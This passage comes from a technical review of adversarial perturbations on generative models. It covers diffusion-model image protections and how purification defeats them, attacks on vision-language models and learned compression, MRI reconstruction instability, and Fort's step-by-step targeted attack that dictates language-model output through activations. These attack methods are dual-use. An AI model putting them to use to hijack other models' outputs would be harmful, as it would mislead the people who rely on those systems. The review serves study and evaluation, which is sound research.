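*VOID* and Xiong and colleagues both chose 8/255 as a compromise between protection and picture quality, while Lee and colleagues adopted it to match an earlier study of video models. These choices are reasonable, but none establishes a natural threshold at 4/255 or 8/255. Zhang and colleagues used 6/255 for their main experiments.

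A simple calculation shows what each doubling can cost. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures the average squared change on a logarithmic scale, and higher values mean a smaller change. If every pixel value changes by the whole budget ε, then

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(1/ε).

The peak signal-to-noise ratio is at least 42 decibels for a perturbation budget of 2/255, 36 for 4/255, 30 for 8/255 and 24 for 16/255.

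Perturbations with the same budget can differ in visibility. VOID scores 34.4 decibels at 8/255, partly because it leaves half of the image unchanged and puts the noise in textured areas, where people are less likely to notice it. Restricting the noise this way raised the SSIM from 0.789 to 0.894 and lowered the average FID only from 350 to 335.

Lee and colleagues allowed for such differences on OpenSora, where their perturbation was more visible than those of two competitors on a learned measure of perceived difference. They repeated the attack at 6/255, which made it about as visible as the competitors. The similarity to the photograph was then 56.5, compared with 66.8 for AdvPaint, the strongest competitor, also at 6/255. Comparing attacks at equal visibility is more informative than comparing them at equal budgets, because a picture's owner cares about what people can see.

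PSNR can also expose inconsistencies. In the comparison by Xiong and colleagues, two competing methods score 28.5 and 29.3 decibels. Scores that low are impossible at 8/255, so those methods must have changed the images more than RotGuard was allowed to. Xu and colleagues report 59.95 decibels at 4/255, which means a typical change of a quarter of a pixel level. That is hard to believe for an attack that moves pixel values by more than one level at each step.

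### Why these sweeps say little about a straight line

Tabacof and colleagues used 100 penalty weights for each pair of pictures, enough to show that the curve has a nearly straight section and a bend. The sweeps on diffusion models used only two to four budgets. Two budgets can't show whether the curve bends, and three or four leave most of it unmeasured.

They measure how far the output has moved from an ordinary edit or from the real person, rather than how close it has come to a target. A curve of this distance has no end point like the target's own reconstruction, so where it flattens, the attack may have stalled, the output may already be useless, or the measure may no longer register further damage.

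FID gives a single value for a whole set of pictures, so it cannot show whether individual pictures respond gradually or suddenly. It is also a squared distance, so if the outputs' features moved in proportion to the budget, doubling the budget would roughly quadruple the FID. The FID did not double for any of the methods that *VOID* tested at both 8/255 and 16/255, which rules out simple proportionality over this range, at least for the features that FID uses.

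The measurements by Zhang and colleagues allow a rough check of whether similarity falls linearly as the perturbation budget grows. For SDEdit at 8/255, a straight line from no protection to 16/255 would give a similarity of 0.63, but the measured value is 0.48, so similarity falls faster up to 8/255 than after it. Part of this difference may come from MS-SSIM, which need not fall in proportion to a distance between pictures. The starting point is also uncertain because SDEdit adds random noise, which is presumably why even unprotected edits score only 0.852.

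In one case, a larger budget does slightly less damage. The PSNR of the StarGAN edits rises from 15.6 to 15.9 decibels when the budget increases from 2/255 to 4/255. The larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does, so the attack missed a more damaging perturbation, perhaps because Zhang and colleagues optimise a distance between features rather than PSNR.

### Does protection need a target?

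The attack by Zhang and colleagues uses a target, as do Mist and ACE, while AdvDM, VOID and the h-space attack are designed only to do damage. A target gives the optimiser a consistent direction. *Targeted attack improves protection against unauthorized diffusion customization*, the ACE paper, makes the case for using one.

In results from Xu and colleagues at 4/255, ACE protected faces better than AdvDM, an early untargeted method, but less well than two later untargeted methods, CAAT and the h-space attack, which needs less computation. With DreamBooth and LoRA, face similarity was 0.69 without protection, 0.76 with AdvDM, 0.61 with ACE, 0.55 with CAAT and 0.51 with the h-space attack. AdvDM made the generated faces more like the real person than they were without protection.

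These methods differ in much more than whether they have a target, so comparing them does not isolate the target's effect. A fair test would use the same network features, optimiser and budget, and change only the direction of the loss. Xu and colleagues also point out that using a target may leave visible traces of the target pattern in the protected picture, which may help a skilled imitator remove it.

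### How much protection survives

An imitator can compress, blur or add noise to a protected picture to try to destroy the perturbation. Purification uses a generative model or an optimiser to rebuild a clean version. The table shows what share of the protection each of three purification methods undid. For example, if protection lowers face similarity from 0.6 to 0.2 and purification raises it to 0.4, purification has undone half of the protection.

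| Protection and budget | Output measure | No protection | Protected | After JPEG | After purification | Effect undone by purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 4/255 | CLIP similarity | 83.1 | 71.9 | – | 77.6 | 51% |
| Xiong and colleagues, IP-Adapter, 8/255 | Face similarity | 0.564 | 0.244 | 0.366 | 0.405 | 50% |
| Lee and colleagues, 8/255 | Similarity to photograph | 89.2 | 65.5 | 74.3 | 74.8 | 39% |

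The purifier in the first row is noisy upscaling, which adds noise to the picture and then enlarges it with a generative model. Hönig and colleagues proposed it in a 2024 paper in which they argued that perturbations cannot reliably protect artists. Noisy upscaling altered the picture heavily, with an SSIM of 0.35, so some of the remaining damage may come from the purifier. Lee and colleagues do not name the video model in their purification table, but the figures fit CogVideoX.

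Compression can cancel much of the benefit of a larger budget. Zhang and colleagues use a default budget of 6/255, and after JPEG compression their perturbation left an MS-SSIM of 0.607. They do not say whether this figure is for SDEdit or StarGAN, but for either model it indicates less damage than an uncompressed perturbation causes at 4/255.

Automatic quality scores are a poor measure of protection. When Xu and colleagues strongly compressed their protected pictures, CLIP-IQA, on which a higher score is taken to mean stronger protection, rose from 31.8 to 39.6. It also rose for every other method, probably because the compression itself made the pictures worse. A control with unprotected pictures compressed in the same way would separate the effect of compression from that of protection.

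Designers have responded by making perturbations intended to withstand purification. Lee and colleagues built a second version of their perturbation using the frequency representation that JPEG uses. JPEG compression undid 13% of the second version's effect, compared with 37% of the first's, and the purifier undid 6%, compared with 39%. They report visibility figures only for the first version, so the second may be easier to see.

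*VOID* reports tests against eight countermeasures. The most effective, DiffShortcut, reduced the FID from 299 to 113 for editing and from 417 to 163 for retraining. The comparison with other protections in the same table is unreliable because it contains patterns that independent measurements would be unlikely to produce. In all six rows for Smooth and ACE, the FID after added noise is exactly 10.00 lower than the original, and one row has the same value, 109.15, under four countermeasures.

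The strongest test in *VOID* is an adaptive one, in which the imitator retrains both the VAE and the denoising network. Since a protected picture looks almost like the original, the imitator can use it as a training target:

1. Encode the protected picture and add noise to its code.
2. Remove the noise in 15 steps, using a caption of the picture as the prompt.
3. Compare the result with the protected picture, pixel by pixel.
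4. Adjust all the networks to reduce the difference, and repeat.

This lowered the FID to 247 on Stable Diffusion v1.5. Adding a penalty that pulls σ back towards its usual value of 1 lowered it to 219. On version 2.1, the two figures were 199 and 176. The pictures remained badly blurred, and *VOID* concludes that adaptive retraining is resource-intensive and still does not give the imitator usable results.

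That conclusion may be too strong. The attack took about two hours on a single data-centre graphics processor, which an imitator could rent. The training loss also barely changed for more than 70 steps, which *VOID* attributes to unstable gradients. Averaging the gradients over many random draws, or using μ as the code, might have stabilised them. The penalty may also not be well chosen, because σ is normally far below 1 in a VAE with only a slight KL penalty.

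Protection also weakens when the imitator uses a model other than the one the perturbation was made for. VOID's perturbations, made on Stable Diffusion v1.5, produced FIDs of 105 and 87 on two newer FLUX models. Lee and colleagues' perturbation, made for CogVideoX, lowered the similarity to the photograph by 24 points on that model, but by only 9 on LTX-Video and 8 on OpenSora.

Each of these purification and transfer tests used a single budget. They show that an imitator can undo much of the damage at 4/255 or 8/255, but not whether or how that share would change with a larger perturbation. An image owner therefore cannot tell from them how much extra noise would make up for purification. *VOID* acknowledges that future attacks may weaken its protection, and recommends combining it with rules on consent and safeguards on the platforms where people post pictures.

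## Whether the trade-off holds for text, compression and image reconstruction

Generative models also write text, compress photographs and rebuild medical scans from incomplete measurements. Researchers have attacked models for all three tasks, but they state perturbation sizes in different norms and units, so the sizes have to be converted before they can be compared.

### Converting between norms and pixel scales

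The root-mean-square (RMS) change describes the typical change per value. For a picture with n values,

RMS change = (L2 norm of the perturbation) / √n.

For the latent attack by Kos and colleagues on the 784 values of an MNIST digit, this gives 2.96/28, or about 0.106 (27/255) on a scale from 0 to 1.

An L∞ budget of 8/255 limits the RMS change to a maximum of 0.031, which a perturbation reaches only if it changes every value by the full budget. The typical change to a digit in 2017 was therefore more than three times that maximum.

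An evaluator also has to check the pixel scale, which a paper may leave unclear. *VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) tests budgets of 20/255 and 0.2. Its pseudocode keeps pixel values between 0 and 255, and on that scale 0.2 would be an invisible change, a fifth of one brightness level. But images altered under the 0.2 budget look clearly different from the originals, with an SSIM as low as 0.64, so the budget must refer to a scale from 0 to 1, where it equals 51/255.

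Even after conversion, perturbations of equal size are not necessarily equally visible. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues also found their perturbations easier to see in flat areas than in textured ones.

### Answers about a picture

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues adapted GRILL, their attack on networks with fading gradients, to two such models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The untargeted attack treated the model's scores for possible next words as the output and the model's internal features as the latent code.

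The damage on Gemma 3 was measured by comparing its answers for 300 original pictures with its answers for the altered ones, using BERT precision and recall, which estimate how much meaning two texts share. Similarity fell as the L∞ budget grew from 0.0005 to 0.0009. GRILL lowered it further than five other attacks did, though they caught up at larger budgets.

More distortion therefore caused more damage, but the largest distortion budget was less than twice the smallest, so the results cannot show whether damage rises linearly over a wider range. GRILL also used about two and a half times as much computation per step as two of the five methods it was compared with, which may explain part of its advantage.

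These budgets are very small. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.0009 is less than a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. If the original has whole-number pixel values, saving the altered picture in an 8-bit format would round every change away. The experiment measures the model's sensitivity to numbers fed directly into it, and a picture posted on a web page could not carry the same perturbation.

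Averaging may also hide sudden changes in individual answers, because an average over 300 pictures can fall smoothly even when each answer changes abruptly. A model that always picks the highest-scoring word gives the same answer until another word scores higher, even if the scores change steadily. In attacks on classifiers, the probabilities jumped in a similar way while the underlying logits moved gradually.

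Brachemi Meftah and colleagues instead tried to hide one object from the model and leave the rest of its description intact. Someone might use this to keep a private detail out of automatic captions. Their attack reduces the attention that the model's image encoder gives to the patches containing the object, and shrinks the features those patches pass on. They then asked the model whether the object was in the picture. The table gives the share of objects that two models still detected, and the SSIM between the original and altered pictures.

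| L∞ budget | BLIP-2, objects detected | BLIP-2, SSIM | Instruct-BLIP, objects detected | Instruct-BLIP, SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20/255 | 30.8% | 0.938 | 39.6% | 0.937 |
| 51/255 | 12.2% | 0.804 | 7.9% | 0.638 |
| No limit | 6.1% | 0.893 | 10.5% | 0.864 |

On BLIP-2, the attack always hid more objects when the perturbation limit was looser. On Instruct-BLIP, it hid slightly fewer objects with no limit than with a limit of 51/255. On both models, the attack produced better-looking pictures with no limit than with a limit of 51/255.

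The reversal on Instruct-BLIP cannot be a property of the model, because an attacker with no limit can still use every perturbation the limit allowed. Some of the gap may be chance, since it is about two standard errors with 1,000 pictures per setting.

The optimiser is the more likely cause. It lowers attention, which is only a proxy for the model's answer, and it stops after 1,500 steps or when progress stalls. The 10.5% would then be images on which it stopped too early or moved in the wrong direction.

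The budget is also a poor measure of distortion because the attack stops once the object is hidden. An unlimited attack may therefore distort the picture far less than its label suggests. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues add that a single limit suits some parts of a picture better than others. An attack that can make large changes to a few textured patches may look better than one that has to spread smaller changes into flat areas. Plotting detection against the measured size of each perturbation, instead of the budget, would show whether the usual trade-off holds here.

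### Controlling a language model through its activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its activations. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much text an attacker could dictate by changing these numbers. The attack was targeted and worked as follows:

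1. Choose a random input text and a random sequence of t tokens as the target.
2. Add a perturbation to the activations of the first a tokens of the input.
3. Adjust the perturbation for up to 300 steps to make the model continue the text with the target sequence.
4. Repeat with longer targets to find t_max, the length at which the success rate falls to 50%.

The result was a straight line,

t_max = κa,

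where κ depends on the model. For the smallest model in the Pythia family, with 70 million parameters, κ was about 24. Controlling the activations of one token let the attacker dictate about 24 tokens, and controlling four would allow about 97.

Fort explains the line by counting bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so choosing 24.2 tokens takes about 378 bits. In the smallest Pythia model, one token's activations are 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. The attacker therefore has to control about 22 bits of input for each bit of output.

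If this explanation is right, it should not matter how the attacker gets the bits. Fort tested this on a larger Pythia model by letting the attack change only a fraction f of the numbers, or requiring one perturbation to work on n texts at once. The results fitted t_max = κfa/n in all 12 settings.

The constant κ is harder to predict than the linear relationship. In theory, κ should grow in proportion to the number of activations per token, but the largest Pythia model has more activations per token than the next largest (2,560 against 2,048) and a lower κ (105 against 128). Microsoft's Phi-1 also has 2,048 activations per token, but its κ is only 43. An evaluator would therefore have to measure κ for each model, and even the measured value may be too low, because a longer or better optimisation might control more text.

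The attacker's budget here is of a different kind, so this line is not another example of the trade-off between distortion and mismatch. The variable a is the number of tokens the attacker controls, and Fort's procedure does not limit how far their activations can move. The equivalent for a picture would be a limit on how many pixels the attacker may repaint, in any colour. Doubling that number might double the attacker's control without showing what happens when the same number of pixels is changed by a larger amount.

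An attacker's control also depends on what they can change. Fort points out that some systems insert pictures or retrieved documents directly as activations, which an attacker could exploit. But someone who alters a picture can reach only the activations that the image encoder can produce, so they have less freedom than the attacker in these experiments. Replacing whole tokens of text gives much less control. On the smallest Pythia model, it took about eight replaced tokens to determine one token of output.

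### Learned image compression

In the kitten scenario, the attacker wants the receiver to see a chosen picture. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Control Your View*, tried this on four compression models using Kodak, a standard set of 24 photographs of 768 by 512 pixels. Two photographs served as targets and the other 22 as starting pictures. The L∞ budgets were 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, or about 15/255, 20/255 and 26/255.

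For a fixed number of steps, a larger budget brought the output closer to the target. With the largest budget and the longest runs, the average PSNR between output and target was 18.3 to 23.2 decibels, depending on the model. This corresponds to a typical pixel-value error of 0.12 to 0.07, which is low enough for the target's main shapes to appear, but the output is still far from a perfect copy.

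Liang and colleagues explain that this attack is difficult because a good compression model reproduces almost any ordinary picture, so a small change to the input causes a similar change in the output. The attacker can then do little more than overlay a faint copy of the target. To do better, the attacker has to find one of the much rarer inputs for which the model greatly amplifies changes.

This account suggests that as the budget grows, the mismatch would fall slowly while the output follows the input, then drop sharply once the budget is large enough to reach inputs that the model amplifies. One model, DCAE, fits this pattern, since extra steps hardly helped below a certain budget. But three budgets are too few to trace a curve, and a better optimiser might reach the amplified inputs with less distortion.

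The optimiser had a large effect in these experiments. In one example on the LALIC model, Liang and colleagues tracked the cosine similarity between the perturbation and the faint copy, where 1 means the two point in the same direction. With a fixed step of 0.005, the similarity was still 0.74 after 500 steps, so the attack had barely moved away from the copy. With a step of 0.01, it fell to 0.21, but the steps were too large for the attack to settle on a good result.

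On all four models, starting with large steps and halving the step size after each fifth of the run worked better than every fixed step size tried. An evaluator using a fixed step size would have concluded that the models resisted targeted attacks. Success still depended on the random starting point, and two of the models needed up to 40,000 steps per picture.

The attack also made the compressed files much larger. On LALIC, the average rose from 0.111 to 2.615 bits per pixel, or from about 5 to 129 kilobytes for one of these photographs. A sender might notice the increase. On another model, HiFi-VRIC, compression did not finish within five minutes.

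But file size is a poor guide to how well the attack worked. On LALIC, two of the fixed-step attacks produced even larger files, at 3.4 and 3.6 bits per pixel, although their outputs were further from the target. All these sizes are for a budget of 0.08, so they do not show how file size grows with distortion.

Other attacks are designed to make the compressed file larger. The perturbations in *MALICE* (2022) mostly left the decompressed picture almost unchanged, but on one model PSNR fell by 43%. A fall of about that size, such as from 35 to 20 decibels, would multiply the typical pixel error by 5.6. The attack limited the perturbation but not the damage to the output.

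*On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Image Compression Against Rate-Distortion Attacks* (2024) describes an untargeted attack that controls both effects. It maximises

γ_r × file size + γ_d × output damage,

within a limit on the perturbation. Setting γ_r to 0 gives an attack on quality alone, while a negative γ_d enlarges the file and protects the picture. These weights trade one kind of harm for another at a given input distortion. Varying them therefore produces a different curve from varying the penalty weight λ.

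### Rebuilding images from measurements

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures the strengths of patterns of different fineness and direction, and software combines these measurements into a picture. To shorten the scan, hospitals record only some of the measurements and use an algorithm to compensate for the missing ones. A neural network can do this well, but a small error in the measurements might cause it to add something to the picture that is not in the patient.

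Nobody normally attacks a scanner. Researchers use adversarial perturbations here to find the worst result that an unlucky error could cause.

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six networks for MRI and computed tomography (CT). They used an untargeted attack, searching for a small perturbation that greatly changed the output. On one MRI network, three perturbations of increasing size degraded the reconstruction from good to almost unrecognisable, although the perturbations themselves were nearly invisible.

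The change looks gradual, but these results don't measure the most damage possible at each perturbation size. Antun and colleagues obtained the smaller perturbations by stopping the optimisation early, so a stronger attack might have done more damage with perturbations of the same size.

In this test, they also perturbed the picture before simulating the scan. *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction* (2020) argues that the perturbation should be added to the measurements instead. The choice affects the measured perturbation size, because an accelerated scan discards part of any change to the picture before it reaches the network.

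Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, plotted curves of output error against perturbation size. They divided the L2 norm of the perturbation by the norm of the measurements, and the L2 norm of the output error by the norm of the true image, so both axes are percentages and don't depend on units. For each noise level, they ran an untargeted attack from several starting points and kept the result with the largest error.

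They attacked more than 25 networks in this way, and also total-variation minimisation, a classical method that penalises abrupt changes in brightness. In every task, at least some networks withstood the attacks as well as the classical method did. In one simulated MRI test, the networks' errors were almost invisible with up to 3% noise.

The same network design can give a gradual or an abrupt error curve over the range of perturbations tested, depending on how it is trained. Genzel and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct MNIST digits from random combinations of their pixels. When the training measurements contained no noise, the network's error jumped at about 15% adversarial noise. Adding random noise to the training data prevented the jump.

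In total-variation minimisation, the reconstruction error is at most a constant times the size of the noise if the image and the measurements meet certain conditions. *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems* (2024) similarly connects robustness in reconstruction with Lipschitz continuity. As with the certified VAEs, such a bound limits the error but does not determine how it grows with perturbation size.

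Some of the damage comes from the perturbed measurements rather than the network. At 8% noise, one network added false ellipses to a test picture made of ellipses. When Genzel and colleagues gave the same measurements to the classical method, the same ellipses appeared, because the perturbation had put them into the measurements. Similarly, an attacker in the kitten scenario might paint part of the bank request onto the kitten. Running a different reconstruction method on the same perturbed measurements is a useful way to check whether the false features are already in the measurements.

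Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, explain that Antun and colleagues had found classical methods stable because they tested them with perturbations created against the networks. Darestani's team attacked four methods separately on ten knee scans, then applied each perturbation to all four. Each method was vulnerable to the perturbations made for it, but those made for a simple trained network had little effect on a classical method, and vice versa.

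Darestani and colleagues plotted the loss of quality against the relative L2 norm of the perturbation. They warn against using the curves to rank the methods, because the attack may have come closer to the worst case for one method than for another. *On Instabilities of Conventional Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction to Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) also found large instabilities in conventional methods. A later review, *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), found no conclusive evidence that learned methods are more sensitive than conventional ones.

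These attacks only aimed to cause damage. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) ran a targeted attack that tried to add a short white line to knee and brain scans without changing the rest of the image. The L∞ budget of 10⁻⁶ can't be compared directly with the much larger budgets used on photographs, because the measurements are in different units from pixel values. When converted directly into images, the perturbed measurements differed from the originals by a normalised error of 0.01 to 0.02. If that means 1% to 2% of the image's own norm, the perturbations are similar in size to the low noise levels that Genzel and colleagues tested.

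Units also complicate the evidence of success. Buğday and colleagues took a final loss of about 10⁻⁸ or less as a sign that the attack had worked. But if typical pixel values in a scan are around 10⁻⁴, an error as large as the pixel values themselves would also give a squared error of 10⁻⁸. On brain scans, the average SSIM between one network's outputs with and without the attack was 0.68. A short line affects only a small part of a picture, so the attack must also have changed much of the rest. The experiment used only one perturbation budget, so it doesn't show how attack success varies with perturbation size.

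### The tasks compared

The table includes autoencoders and diffusion models for comparison. The last column shows how strong the evidence is for the shape of the curve. This evidence can be weak even when the attack clearly works.

| Task and study | Attack | Dial | Output measure | Shape | Evidence for the shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders, Tabacof and colleagues | Targeted | Penalty weight | L2 distance to target | Nearly linear, then flat | Moderate: 100 weights per pair, but small models and a judgement by eye |
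| Protecting pictures from diffusion models, several studies | Mostly untargeted | L∞ budget | Similarity, quality or FID | Often saturating, with exceptions | Weak: two to four budgets per study |
| Answers about pictures, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues | Untargeted | L∞ budget | Similarity of meaning | Damage grows; form unclear | Weak: less than a doubling of the budget |
| Hiding an object, Brachemi Meftah and colleagues | Aimed at one object | L∞ budget | Share of objects detected | Steady fall on one model, small reversal on another | Weak: three settings and early stopping |
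| Dictating text, Fort | Targeted | Number of tokens whose activations the attacker controls | Number of output tokens dictated | Linear | Good for this dial: eight models; no evidence about perturbation size |
| Compression, Liang and colleagues | Targeted | L∞ budget | PSNR and similarity to target | Closer match with a larger budget; possibly abrupt on one model | Weak: three budgets and a strong effect of the optimiser |
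| Image reconstruction, Antun and colleagues | Untargeted | Early stopping | Visible damage | Gradual by eye | Weak: a few example pictures |
| Image reconstruction, Genzel and colleagues | Untargeted | Relative L2 budget | Relative error | Error grows with noise; abrupt for a network trained without noise | Moderate: full curves and repeated starts, but the jump comes from one ablation |
| MRI, Darestani and colleagues | Untargeted | Relative L2 budget | Loss of picture quality | Damage grows; form unclear | Weak: ten scans and attacks of uncertain strength |
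| MRI, Buğday and colleagues | Targeted | L∞ budget | Match to a picture with an added line | Unknown | None: one budget |
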